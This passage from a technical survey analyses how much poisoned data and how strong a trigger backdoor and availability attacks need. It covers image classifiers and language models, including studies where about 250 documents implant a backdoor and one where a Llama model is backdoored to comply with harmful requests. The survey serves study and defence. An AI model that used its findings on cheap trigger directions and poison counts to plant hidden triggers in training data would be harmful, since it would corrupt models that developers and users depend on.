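E is the method's average error on data from the poisoned mixture. h is the share of a class's clean inputs that lie at least α/4 from the class centre along the trigger direction, taken from the class where this share is larger. The bounds assume that the clean data thin out with distance from the centre, and that the trigger is either perpendicular to the line between the class centres or long enough relative to that line.

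These bounds depend on the trigger's strength, its direction and the share π of samples that are poisoned. A stronger trigger reduces h, and so does a direction in which the clean data thin out quickly. A smaller π lowers the error bound on clean inputs but raises it on triggered ones, where the errors are divided by π. Matching lower bounds show that some damage is unavoidable when the trigger moves samples to where clean data are common, because the model cannot assign two labels to the same region.

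For normally distributed data, h falls extremely fast as α grows, so the budget curve is much flatter than either of Seddik and Seddik's. Suppose that E is zero and the standard deviation in the trigger direction is 1. At π = 0.5%, a strength of 16 makes h about 0.00006, so the average error on triggered inputs is at most 1.3% and the attack succeeds at least 97% of the time. At π = 0.005%, a strength of 20 gives a similar guarantee. The strength that suffices grows only with the square root of log(1/π), because a flexible enough learner can treat any well-separated cluster as its own class, however small.

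However, E is not zero in practice, and it too is divided by π. Wang and colleagues note that the squared error of common flexible methods, such as averaging over nearby samples, often falls only at a rate of about N^(−2/(p+2)), where p is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a million samples, this is about 0.1 before constant factors, far above the small values of π that matter here. The bound therefore guarantees nothing, and the attack's success depends on whether the method responds to a tiny cluster of samples.

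Wang and colleagues also show that, for normally distributed data and a fixed poisoned share, α² must grow in proportion to the logarithm of N. More data requires a stronger trigger because they count an attack as successful only if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs both stay within a constant multiple of the clean model's error. The clean model's error falls with more data, so the attack has to meet a stricter standard.

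Their image experiments confirm that trigger strength matters. With a square patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, raising the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30 increased the success rate from 87% to 99%. Clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93%, in line with what Flynn and colleagues found later.

### A single poisoned sample

Wang and colleagues left open when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) answered this for a single poisoned sample in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Their attacker needs only general facts, such as the size of the training set, the largest possible length R of an input and the training settings, and does not need to know the individual training samples.

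For a linear classifier, the defender minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the summed hinge loss. The attacker adds one sample of length α in a random direction, labelled with the target class. The proof weighs this sample against all the others:

1. As long as the model's output on the poisoned sample is below 1, the sample contributes Cα² to that output.
2. Each clean sample can reduce the output by at most CταR, where τ is the largest cosine of the angle between the poisoned sample and any clean one. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most data, so τ is small.
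3. The poisoned sample therefore prevails if Cα² − CNταR exceeds 1, which holds if α > ½(NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/C)).

At test time, the attacker adds B times the poisoned sample to an input, where B is the largest absolute value of the model's output. This raises the output by at least B, so any negative output becomes zero or higher. The test-time trigger may therefore be much stronger than the one used in training.

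If τ stays fixed, the sufficient strength grows in proportion to N, faster than the √N that the linear budget curve gives for a single sample. The growth is faster because the proof assumes that every clean sample opposes the poisoned one as strongly as possible. If the trigger is perpendicular to all the clean data, the condition becomes α > 1/√C, which is independent of N when the defender sums the loss over samples with C fixed. If the defender averages the loss instead, C is proportional to 1/N, and the sufficient strength is again proportional to √N.

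Peinemann and colleagues also prove a version for multilayer neural networks, which additionally requires knowing how sharply the network's output can change near the poisoned sample. In experiments on seven data sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, their attacks reached a 100% success rate with poisoned samples much shorter than the proofs require, without noticeably harming clean performance. They did not study whether a defender could detect the sample. The filters discussed earlier would easily catch a sample whose length grows with the training set.

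### The cheapest trigger direction

A trigger of fixed strength is most effective in the direction in which the clean data vary least. In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, T is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. If the trigger lies along one of the data's principal axes, and the data have standard deviation s in that direction, then T = 1/s. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, and therefore to s. In the worked example, choosing a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1 lowers the required strengths at a source-class share of 1% from 25 and 6 to 2.5 and 0.6.

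Seddik and Seddik write in one sentence that directions of large variance need a weaker trigger, but their own formula implies the opposite. In their experiments on fitted image data, they placed the trigger along the direction of largest variance, which requires the strongest trigger according to the formula. This choice affects the strengths they measured but not the exponents, because T only multiplies the whole curve by a constant.

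The other two theories agree with the formula. Wang and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the direction of smallest variance minimises the error on both clean and triggered inputs as the data set grows. Flynn and colleagues prove that this direction gives the largest learned weight under squared error. They also tested triggers of strength 0.5 on the ResNet-18 along 20 directions, from high variance to low, and the attack worked best along the low-variance directions.

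A simulation by Wang and colleagues is weaker evidence. Triggers perpendicular to the line between the two class centres worked best, but in their two-dimensional data this was also the direction of smallest variance, so either property could explain the result.

Choosing a low-variance direction makes the trigger smaller, but the poisoned samples are just as unusual statistically because the attacker still has to move them by the same number of standard deviations, A. A person looking at the image may miss the smaller change, but a filter that measures each direction relative to its normal variation would detect it as easily as before. Along a high-variance direction, the trigger has to be larger but is no more unusual statistically.

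The theories differ on what happens when the clean data don't vary in some direction, as with a pixel that is black in every image. Wang and colleagues prove that a trigger of any size above zero then succeeds, which they offer as an explanation for invisible triggers. But their criterion applies only in the limit of unlimited data and, as Peinemann and colleagues point out, allows an arbitrarily large constant between the error on triggered inputs and the clean model's error. In the formula of Flynn and colleagues, the learned weight depends on 1/(λ + τs²), where λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and τ is a positive constant set by the training problem. Once s² is well below λ/τ, reducing it further gains the attacker almost nothing. A defender who penalises large weights therefore forces the attacker to use a trigger of some minimum size even in a direction where the clean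 data don't vary, and that minimum grows as the poisoned share shrinks.

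## Image experiments that vary both constraints

Under the first-order estimate for small changes, damage depends on the product of the two limits, rπ, so an attacker can offset halving one by doubling the other. Backdoor attacks do not follow this rule because the trigger acts both in training and at test time. In experiments on image classifiers, attacks without triggers also deviate from it, in ways that depend on the attacker's goal. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy and 1% of the training set is 500 images.

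### Mixing clean images back in

When an indiscriminate attacker can alter every image, the size of the change hardly matters. *FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) built unlearnable examples whose false cues survive blurring, then varied the cap on the change to each pixel value from 2/255 to 32/255. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered images reached 11.0% accuracy at the smallest cap and 8.5% at the largest. The attack already worked at the smallest cap, and raising the cap sixteenfold lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

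The share of images poisoned matters far more than the cap on each change. When the same attack used the usual cap of 8/255 but left 10% of the images clean, the network still reached 83% accuracy. This attack does little harm, while a cap of 2/255 on every image reduces the network to guessing, even though the product of r and π is 3.6 times as large for the 8/255 attack.

When 80% of the training images are perturbed, accuracy may drop just because the network has only a fifth as many clean images to learn from. Researchers therefore compare a model trained on all the images with one trained on only the clean ones. If the two are equally accurate, the perturbed images were useless for training but did no harm. The attack has damaged the model only if adding the perturbed images makes it less accurate.

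Cai and colleagues ran this test on six methods, and *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) ran it on eight, some of which use blurring filters or single-pixel changes instead of a small cap on every pixel. Both used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, with the range across methods for the mixed data:

| Perturbed share | *FUSE*, mixed | *FUSE*, clean images alone | *Imperfect Restoration*, mixed | *Imperfect Restoration*, clean images alone |
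|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94–95% | 94% | 93–94% | 92% |
| 40% | 92–94% | 93% | 91–93% | 92% |
| 60% | 90–92% | 90% | 90–91% | 88% |
| 80% | 84–87% | 84% | 86–88% | 77% |
| 90% | 83–86% | 83% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 9–16% | – | 10–33% | – |

None of these attacks did noticeable harm once a tenth or more of the images were clean. The two papers disagree on whether the network learned something from the perturbed images. When 80% of the images were perturbed, including them in training raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points in one paper and by at most 3 in the other. The accuracies on mixed data are almost the same, so the disagreement comes mainly from the models trained on the 10,000 clean images alone, which reached 77% in one paper and 84% in the other. Differences in training could explain that gap. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* describes performance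 with and without the perturbed images as similar, but its results support this only at low shares of perturbed images, not at 80%.

Pretrained networks behave the same way. In the study of pretraining described earlier, Li and colleagues left 10% of the images clean and fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18. The network reached 68% accuracy when fine-tuned on the clean images alone and 72% to 83% when fine-tuned on mixtures of clean and poisoned images. The 72% came from their own attack, which had reduced accuracy to 14% when every image was poisoned.

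The effect of poisoning seems to depend on the share of each class that is perturbed, rather than the share of the whole dataset. Cai and colleagues also perturbed only the bird images, which make up 10% of CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy on birds fell to almost zero, while the other classes were largely unaffected. With no clean birds in the training data, the network could fit the bird images using the false cue alone. To fit even a few clean birds, it would have had to learn what birds look like, because the cue does not help classify them.

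### An attack designed for mixed data

To do harm despite the clean images, an attacker must therefore teach the network something false about ordinary images. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (Yu and Sakuma, 2025) attributes the failure of earlier methods to a conflict between two steps of the optimisation. The attacker searches for perturbations that raise the error on clean test images, but each simulated training run lowers the error on clean training images of the same kind.

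Their parameter matching attack avoids this conflict by aiming at a "destination model", a network trained on the clean images plus mislabelled copies of the images that the attacker controls. The attacker trains this network alongside a second one, which receives the same images with perturbations and correct labels. After each training step, the attacker adjusts the perturbations to move the second network's parameters closer to those of the first. As in the model-targeted attacks described earlier, the attacker chooses a bad model first and then looks for data that lead to it.

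Yu and Sakuma varied the magnitude and volume limits together on one grid. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. The network reached 94.2% when trained on clean data.

| Cap on each pixel value | 20% perturbed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 93.5% | 92.3% | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| 16/255 | 92.7% | 91.1% | 83.9% | 78.0% |
| 25/255 | 88.4% | 72.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |

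The product rule seems to hold for the weaker attacks, but damage isn't proportional to the product over the full range. Perturbing 40% of the images by up to 8/255 causes a loss of 1.9 points, and perturbing 20% by up to 16/255 causes a loss of 1.5. Doubling the product, to 80% at 8/255 or 40% at 16/255, raises the loss to 3.3 and 3.1 points respectively. Doubling it again, to 80% at 16/255, raises the loss about fivefold, to 16.2 points.

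Larger changes to fewer images also start to do more damage than the rule predicts. The products for 60% at 16/255 and 40% at 25/255 are almost equal, but the first caused a drop of 10.3 points and the second 22.2. In the same comparison on three other data sets (house numbers, a 100-class version of CIFAR and a subset of ImageNet), the larger change again did more damage, though by only two to four points.

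These losses overstate the effect of the perturbed share, because Yu and Sakuma compare every result with a model trained on the full clean data set. Judging by the mixing experiments above, when 80% of the images are perturbed, a model trained on only the remaining clean images would reach perhaps 77% to 84% accuracy. The 78.0% at a cap of 16/255 may therefore be due mostly to the shortage of clean images. At 8/255, the network reached 90.9%, well above that range, so the perturbed images still helped it learn.

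In a version of the experiment where the attacker knows the defender's clean images, perturbations of 25/255 reduced accuracy to 71.5%, 63.8% and 57.8% when 40%, 60% and 80% of the training images were perturbed. These figures are about 20 to 27 points below what the mixing experiments suggest for the clean images alone. Most of the decline between 40% and 80% therefore came from having fewer clean images rather than from additional damage by the perturbed ones. This comparison is approximate because it combines results from networks that different groups trained in different ways.

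Yu and Sakuma set the minimum perturbed share for a useful effect at 40%, because at 20% even the largest change produced a drop of only 5.8 points. They argue that this requirement is not excessive for a data owner who wants to prevent unauthorised training. To push the share below 40%, an unauthorised trainer would need more than one and a half times as many clean images as perturbed ones, and could then do without the perturbed ones. The 40% minimum applies only to a cap of 25/255, about three times the usual one. At 8/255, no share they tested below 100% was enough.

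Raising the cap does not make the older attacks effective when part of the training data is clean. Yu and Sakuma tested six of them at the same cap of 25/255 and a seventh, based on blurring filters, at its original settings. With 80% of the data poisoned, the networks still reached 86% to 94% accuracy, compared with 8% to 22% when all of it was poisoned. A stronger false cue does not help the attacker more, because the network has to learn the images' content anyway.

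*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests the product rule more directly. The attacker alters recorded data from which a simulated walking robot learns. The experiments kept the product constant by reducing the share of altered records from 50% to 33% and 25% while raising the cap from 0.01 to 0.015 and 0.02. Without an attack, the robot scored 3,718. When the attacker chose records at random, it scored 2,129, 2,658 and 2,331. When the attacker could also divide the total budget freely, giving more to the most influential records, it scored 681, 924 and 795. Under both strategies, the damage was similar for all three combinations, as the rule predicts. However, the test varies each limit only by a factor of two and does not measure what happens when the product changes.

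### Changing a single prediction

Targeted attacks need far fewer images. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) first demonstrated a clean-label attack on deep networks trained from scratch. The attack simulates two training steps, measures how they affect the prediction for the target image, and adjusts the poisoned images accordingly. It averages over 24 networks at different stages of training so that the poisoned images also work on networks the attacker has never seen. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 and also shift colours slightly.

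In one set of experiments, the attacker altered photographs of dogs so that the network would classify a chosen bird as a dog. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network gave that label. With 1% of the training set poisoned, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across three network designs and two pairs of classes. Success rates fell most when the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, but some attacks still worked with 0.01%, or five images. If the victim only fine-tuned a network that the attacker already had, about 25 poisoned images were enough for a 100% success rate.

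Huang and colleagues also tested several caps with the poisoned share fixed at 1%. Raising the cap made the attack more successful, but a cap of 2 out of 255 on pixel changes, combined with a tighter limit on colour shifts, still had a notable effect. This test used a single bird photograph as its target, and success varied greatly between target images in their other experiments, so it does not establish a general rate of exchange between the cap and the share.

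Later replications confirm that poisoning about 1% of the data is often enough, but also show that success varies widely between targets. Xu and colleagues ran the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* on 100 plane photographs, trying to induce each of the nine wrong labels. With 1% of the data poisoned, the average success rate was 79%. The attack worked in all eight training runs for 59% of the image-label combinations, but in fewer than 40% of the runs for 17% of them.

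The number of poisoned images matters mainly for hard targets. Xu and colleagues found that attacks on the dog photographs that clean models classify most consistently succeeded 96% of the time at a poison share of 0.75%, 74% at 0.5% and 59% at 0.25%. Attacks on the least consistently classified dogs still succeeded 95% of the time at 0.25%, so an attacker who can choose an easy target needs much less poison. Success also depends on the network. With a VGG-13 in place of the ResNet-18, attacks on the most consistently classified images in two tests succeeded only 9% and 22% of the time at a poison share of 1%.

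These studies vary the share at a fixed cap or the cap at a fixed share, so they do not provide a grid like Yu and Sakuma's. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, tests targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with caps of 8, 16 and 22, always using 500 poisoned images. Such experiments can show that each limit matters, but not whether a targeted attacker can make up for halving one by doubling the other.

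Success rates are also hard to compare with losses of accuracy. A 79% success rate means that most attempts to change one prediction work, while a 22-point loss of accuracy means that more than two thousand of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images change from right to wrong. The networks and training methods also differ. The main *MetaPoison* experiments used a six-layer network and left out the usual random cropping and flipping of training images. Cropping and flipping slightly weaken the attack.

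*MetaPoison* allows a fairer comparison because Huang and colleagues used the same method for both goals. When they changed the attacker's score from the error on one image to the average error on many held-out images, the poisoned data raised the network's overall error by only a few percentage points. An intermediate goal, changing the predictions for five different images, still had success rates above 10%. The contrast between the goals therefore persists when the attack method is the same.

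### Why the goal decides which constraint binds

To lower accuracy on all images, the attacker must counteract the whole clean data set. Each clean image trains the network to classify similar images correctly, including the test images. A perturbation that would cause errors on many test images therefore also raises the training loss on many clean ones, and training corrects for it. The attacker can avoid this by altering every image, in which case tiny changes suffice, or can try to outweigh the effect of the clean images by making large changes to a large share of the data.

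Clean training data do much less to prevent a change to a single prediction. The attacker needs to move the boundary between two classes only near one image, and most of the clean data lie far from that part of the boundary. The poisoned images can all shift the boundary in the same direction, and the few clean images near the target may counteract them only weakly. This also explains why the targets that clean models classify least consistently are the easiest, since a small shift of the boundary changes their predicted labels.

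Huang and colleagues explain their weak indiscriminate results in similar terms. When the goal is an average over many held-out images, the same poisoned images must affect many targets at once, and a change that helps with one target may do nothing for another or even work against it. With one target, the attacker can devote every pixel of every poisoned image to it.

The gradient-cancelling thresholds described earlier roughly indicate the difference. The proven minimum amount of poison is about a quarter of the clean data for the badly damaged models of Lu and colleagues, but on average no more than 0.34% for the single misclassified images that Xu and colleagues studied. Real attacks do not meet these thresholds exactly, but the roughly hundredfold gap is consistent with the experiments.

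An indiscriminate attacker with a small cap is limited by volume. The attack still works with a cap of 2/255 if the attacker can alter every image, but raising the cap to 8/255 does not make up for leaving a tenth of the images clean. A targeted attacker can succeed even when both the cap and the share of poisoned images are small. Whether a larger cap or more poisoned images would help more depends on the target, because attacks on the easiest targets already succeed nearly 100% of the time with well below 1% of the images poisoned.

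## Number or share: measuring volume as training sets grow

The image experiments used training sets of fixed size, but developers train larger language models on more text. If a training set grows twentyfold, an attacker might need twenty times as many poisoned samples or just the same number as before.

Most of the theory so far implies that an attacker needs twenty times as many poisoned samples to have the same effect on a training set twenty times as large. The first-order gain from k poisoned samples is proportional to k/N, the bound of Steinhardt and colleagues contains the same ratio, and the error that poisoning adds to an average depends only on the poisoned share, π. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues is an exception, because the number of replacements it requires grows in proportion to √N. A set twenty times as large therefore requires only about 4.5 times as many.

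### The same 250 documents at every size

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues, examined this question by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, or 12 to 260 billion tokens in total. The two smallest sizes were also trained on half and double their usual amount, so the smallest training set had 6 billion tokens.

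Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document consisted of an extract from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

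The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. The share fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack. If success had depended on the share, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 5,400 documents.

In this comparison, model size grew with the data. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have hidden any weakening of the attack by the extra clean text. The attack worked about equally well when model size was held fixed and the usual amount of data was halved or doubled, but the amount of clean text in those runs varied only fourfold.

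Souly and colleagues found further support for this result by testing a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at three points in its training, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of text. They trained each version on batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. All three versions learned the backdoor after about four batches, however much clean text they had already seen. When the researchers mixed poisoned and clean text, the attack's success again followed the number of poisoned samples seen so far, at poison shares from 0.1% to 5%. Putting many poisoned samples in one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

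Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller data set, gave similar results. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed. For GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80% with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples.

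Souly and colleagues fitted these results with formulas in which the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of N. Under these formulas, making the fine-tuning set 100 times larger raises the number needed for 80% success by about 11% for Llama and 17% for GPT-3.5-turbo. They warn that other formulas could fit about as well within the range they tested.

The number of poisoned samples an attack needs depends on how the developer trains the model. In a GPT-3.5-turbo training set of 1,000 samples, raising the learning rate (the size of each update) sixteenfold cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned samples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean data afterwards removed the backdoor almost completely.

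### Harder behaviours need more poison

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours and did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their small trial suggests it may not, since training the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

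Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a harder case, in which the backdoor had to survive a full course of clean training after pretraining. It was meant to make an agent, a model that operates a computer, run an attacker's command. In models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, the success rate was 0% with 250 poisoned documents and at most 1.4% with 2,500, even though a prompt counted as a success if one of 32 attempts worked.

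This does not contradict the earlier result, because both the behaviour and the test were more demanding, but it shows that 250 is not a general figure. The counts from Hu and colleagues do not establish whether number or share matters either. With 50,000 documents, the success rates at the three sizes were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Each rate came from a single run, and together they show no trend.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuning study, gives clearer evidence for a related behaviour. Across 161 runs, whether a backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, and no backdoor did with fewer than 750. The threshold thus varies greatly between behaviours, but for a given behaviour and training method it seems to depend little on the amount of clean data.

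### Overall quality depends on the share

The result is different for an attacker who wants to make the model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share of its training tokens. They prove what should happen in a smooth model that training brings to its minimum:

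1. The training loss is (1 − π) times the clean loss plus π times the loss on the poison.
2. For small π, adding the poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to π.
3. The clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance, and therefore to π².

The rule holds exactly in the 100-point data set. If added points at (1, −1) make up a share π of the data, the slope falls from 1 to 1 − 2π. The squared error on each clean point is then 4π², which is 0.0004 at a share of 1% and 0.04 at 10%.

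The proof was a response to experiments in which Halder and colleagues trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on clean or poisoned text. The relative rise in perplexity was approximately Cπᵃ, but the exponent a was not a whole number and changed during training. At the end of planned training, both a and C were higher in larger models. Smooth models allow only whole-number exponents, so the proof must leave out something that happens in real training.

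Their explanation involves heavy tails, meaning that rare, extreme examples carry much of the information in the data. Suppose a learner caps the influence of any one example at τ. A low cap discards some of what the extreme clean examples teach, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β). A high cap gives the poison more influence and causes an error proportional to πτ^γ. The constants β and γ depend on the data and the attack. If the cap balances the two errors, each is proportional to π^(β/(β+γ)). The loss grows with the square of the error, which gives

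a = 2β/(β + γ).

If the chance of an example larger than u falls as u^(−q), then β is q − 1. With γ = 1, the power becomes 2 − 2/q, which is 1 for q = 2 and 1.5 for q = 4. Squaring the rates √π and π^(3/4) from the table on estimating an average gives the same powers. In that problem, the defender also had to decide how far to trust extreme values. As the tails get lighter, the power rises back toward 2.

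That calculation assumes plenty of data. Halder and colleagues also solved a regression in which each sample affects only one of many parameters. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of samples, each parameter receives only a few clean samples, and one poisoned sample can spoil it. The share π determines how many parameters are spoiled, and the power is q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. If the samples greatly outnumber the parameters, clean data dilute the poison in every parameter, and the power is 2 − 2/q.

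The link to language models is less certain, since their training has no explicit cap of this kind. Halder and colleagues propose that limited training time plays the same role. Training changes a model slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat, so stopping early leaves those directions partly unlearned. In one small model, they found the heavy-tailed curvature pattern that the argument depends on. They still have to assume that training stops near when the two errors balance, and they call the connection a modelling hypothesis.

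For an attacker with a fixed amount of poison, dilution reduces the damage whenever the power is positive. If a training set grows twentyfold and C stays the same, the loss of quality falls by a factor of 400 for a power of 2, 20 for a power of 1, and 4.5 for a power of 0.5. In older work on indiscriminate attacks, Lu, Kamath and Yu also found larger training sets harder to poison, and their minimum amount of poison for logistic regression is a share of the training set.

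### Why the attacker's goal decides

The two pretraining studies used similar poison. In some runs, Halder and colleagues also used a trigger followed by random text, but they measured the model's performance on clean text rather than its response to the trigger. Both rules can therefore hold for the same poisoned training set, one for each kind of damage.

A small regression shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature of the input equals α when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and no clean sample contains the trigger. Clean data then have no direct effect on the weight of this feature. The k poisoned samples pull the weight towards the attacker's goal, and only a penalty on large weights, of total strength Λ, holds it back. If the clean data keep the rest of the model fixed, squared error moves the output on triggered inputs by a fraction

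kα²/(kα² + Λ)

of the distance the attacker wants. The size of the training set does not appear. With α = 1 and Λ = 100, 250 poisoned samples cover 71% of the distance, whether there are a thousand clean samples or a billion.

The share of poisoned samples matters again if the penalty grows with the data. This happens when the defender averages the loss over all samples and keeps the penalty's weight relative to that average fixed. A training set twenty times larger then raises Λ to 2,000, and the same 250 samples cover only 11% of the distance. Peinemann and colleagues' result for a single poisoned sample also depended on how the penalty was set.

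All the clean data counteracts poison meant to lower overall quality, as it did in the image experiments, but little of it counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean data can still weaken such a backdoor because one weight in a real network serves many purposes, and further clean training did slowly weaken the German backdoor in Pythia.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, in reply to a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers added to the training set 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned copy answered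 in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. It never answered in German without that mention.

Longer training does not explain the change, since training for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the training set at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 59% with 30% of the lists poisoned, and was zero when all or none of them were poisoned.

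Their explanation is that the poisoned lists alone do not reveal what the hidden tendency belongs to. The name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together, and training tends to link the tendency to the task, which is the more prominent feature. Clean lists show the same task without the tendency, so only the name is left to account for it. In a simple regression model, the copy acquires a fraction

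1/(1 + c/k + c/(a + qn))

of the original model's tendency. Here n is the number of clean samples, and q measures how closely they resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the tendency to the task and to the name. With the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the fraction for 5,000 poisoned samples is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching samples. As n grows without limit, it approaches k/(k + c). This is the trigger formula above with α = 1 and Λ = c, so in this limit only the number of poisoned samples matters.

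The experiments also showed that the model needed a minimum number of poisoned lists to learn the behaviour, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones. When the poisoned share was so low that a batch contained fewer than one poisoned sample on average, more clean data weakened the effect again.

The effect also occurred in a small classifier of handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. The model then classified only 10% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 61%, while adding 9,000 clean images of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6%. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the added images, so the clean images of those digits only helped the backdoor spread to other digits.

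Clean data do not always help the attacker. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers brought the German rate to 0%. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which dilution protected the model. In one, a backdoor planted in human-preference data failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. Their own language-model results come from fine-tuning two small models on specially constructed data, so these results do not show that adding ordinary web text would strengthen an attack on pretraining.

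### Testing the budget curve as an explanation

The flatter budget curve of Seddik and Seddik, α ∝ π^(−1/4), can only partly explain the constant number of documents. Under this curve, the trigger strength an attacker needs rises more slowly as the poisoned share falls, but it still rises, whereas Souly and colleagues used the same trigger at every size.

If the trigger strength is fixed, the success rate in their model depends only on the share of training samples that are poisoned, with or without feature learning. A training set twenty times as large therefore needs twenty times as many poisoned samples for the same success rate.

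In the earlier example with S = 1.5, a trigger that works 90% of the time at the 600-million-parameter model's poisoned share would work about 15% of the time at the 13-billion-parameter model's share, which is about 22 times smaller. Both the linear and the feature-learning version predict this drop. To keep the success rate at 90% at the smaller share, the attacker would need a trigger 2.2 times as strong against the feature-learning version and 4.7 times as strong against the linear one. As the share approaches zero, the success rate falls to the clean model's error rate of 7%.

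If larger language models respond more strongly to the same trigger, that might supply the missing factor of 2.2, but it would not explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same while the training set grew a hundredfold. For that growth, the budget curve would require a trigger 3.2 times as strong, yet the same trigger worked with almost the same number of poisoned samples. The poisoned share of the largest language model's training data was also about 3,000 times smaller than any share at which Seddik and Seddik tested their exponents.

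A more likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. The budget curve assumes that clean data vary in the trigger's direction, which makes a weak trigger hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. If that variation shrinks to zero, the trigger's strength in standard deviations grows without limit, and both versions of the model reach their maximum success rate at any share of poisoned data. This implies that a single poisoned document would be enough, but 100 documents failed. In the small regression, the penalty Λ sets a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a language model, the limit on how much each training update changes the model could have a similar effect.

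### Measuring the size of a change to text

Trigger strength also has no clear meaning for text. A pixel value can change by 1 out of 255, but a writer either replaces a word or leaves it alone. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, and researchers can measure distances between those lists, but an attacker who submits text cannot use a point halfway between two tokens. The number of words changed is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase may change nearly every word and keep the meaning. Researchers have therefore not agreed on a magnitude constraint for text, and they limit the attacker in other ways.

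One way to measure volume is to count edits, as the ℓ0 norm counts changed pixel values. To make each poisoned sample in the Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues inserted a trigger into a 2,048-token extract and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation, which changed about 15% of the extract. Edits can't be counted in a document that the attacker writes from scratch, however, because there is no original to compare it with.

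Document length can be measured for any text, and Halder and colleagues set their poison budget in tokens. The choice of unit can change a comparison considerably. Hu and colleagues' 250 documents contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth as many as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250, and still had almost no effect, so document length alone does not explain the different results. Length is a finer measure of volume, because a limit on length restricts how much the attacker writes but not how unusual the writing is.

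A magnitude constraint is meant to keep the poison inconspicuous, and plausibility comes closest to measuring that. A reader would notice a page of random tokens, and a filter for high-perplexity text would flag it. The poisoned number lists of Clarke and colleagues would pass both checks because they contained only numbers in the requested format. But plausibility has no natural unit, and it depends on the reader or filter judging the text. Without an agreed scale for α, researchers can measure how many poisoned documents an attack needs but cannot draw a budget curve for text like the one for images.

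## What can be guaranteed under each constraint

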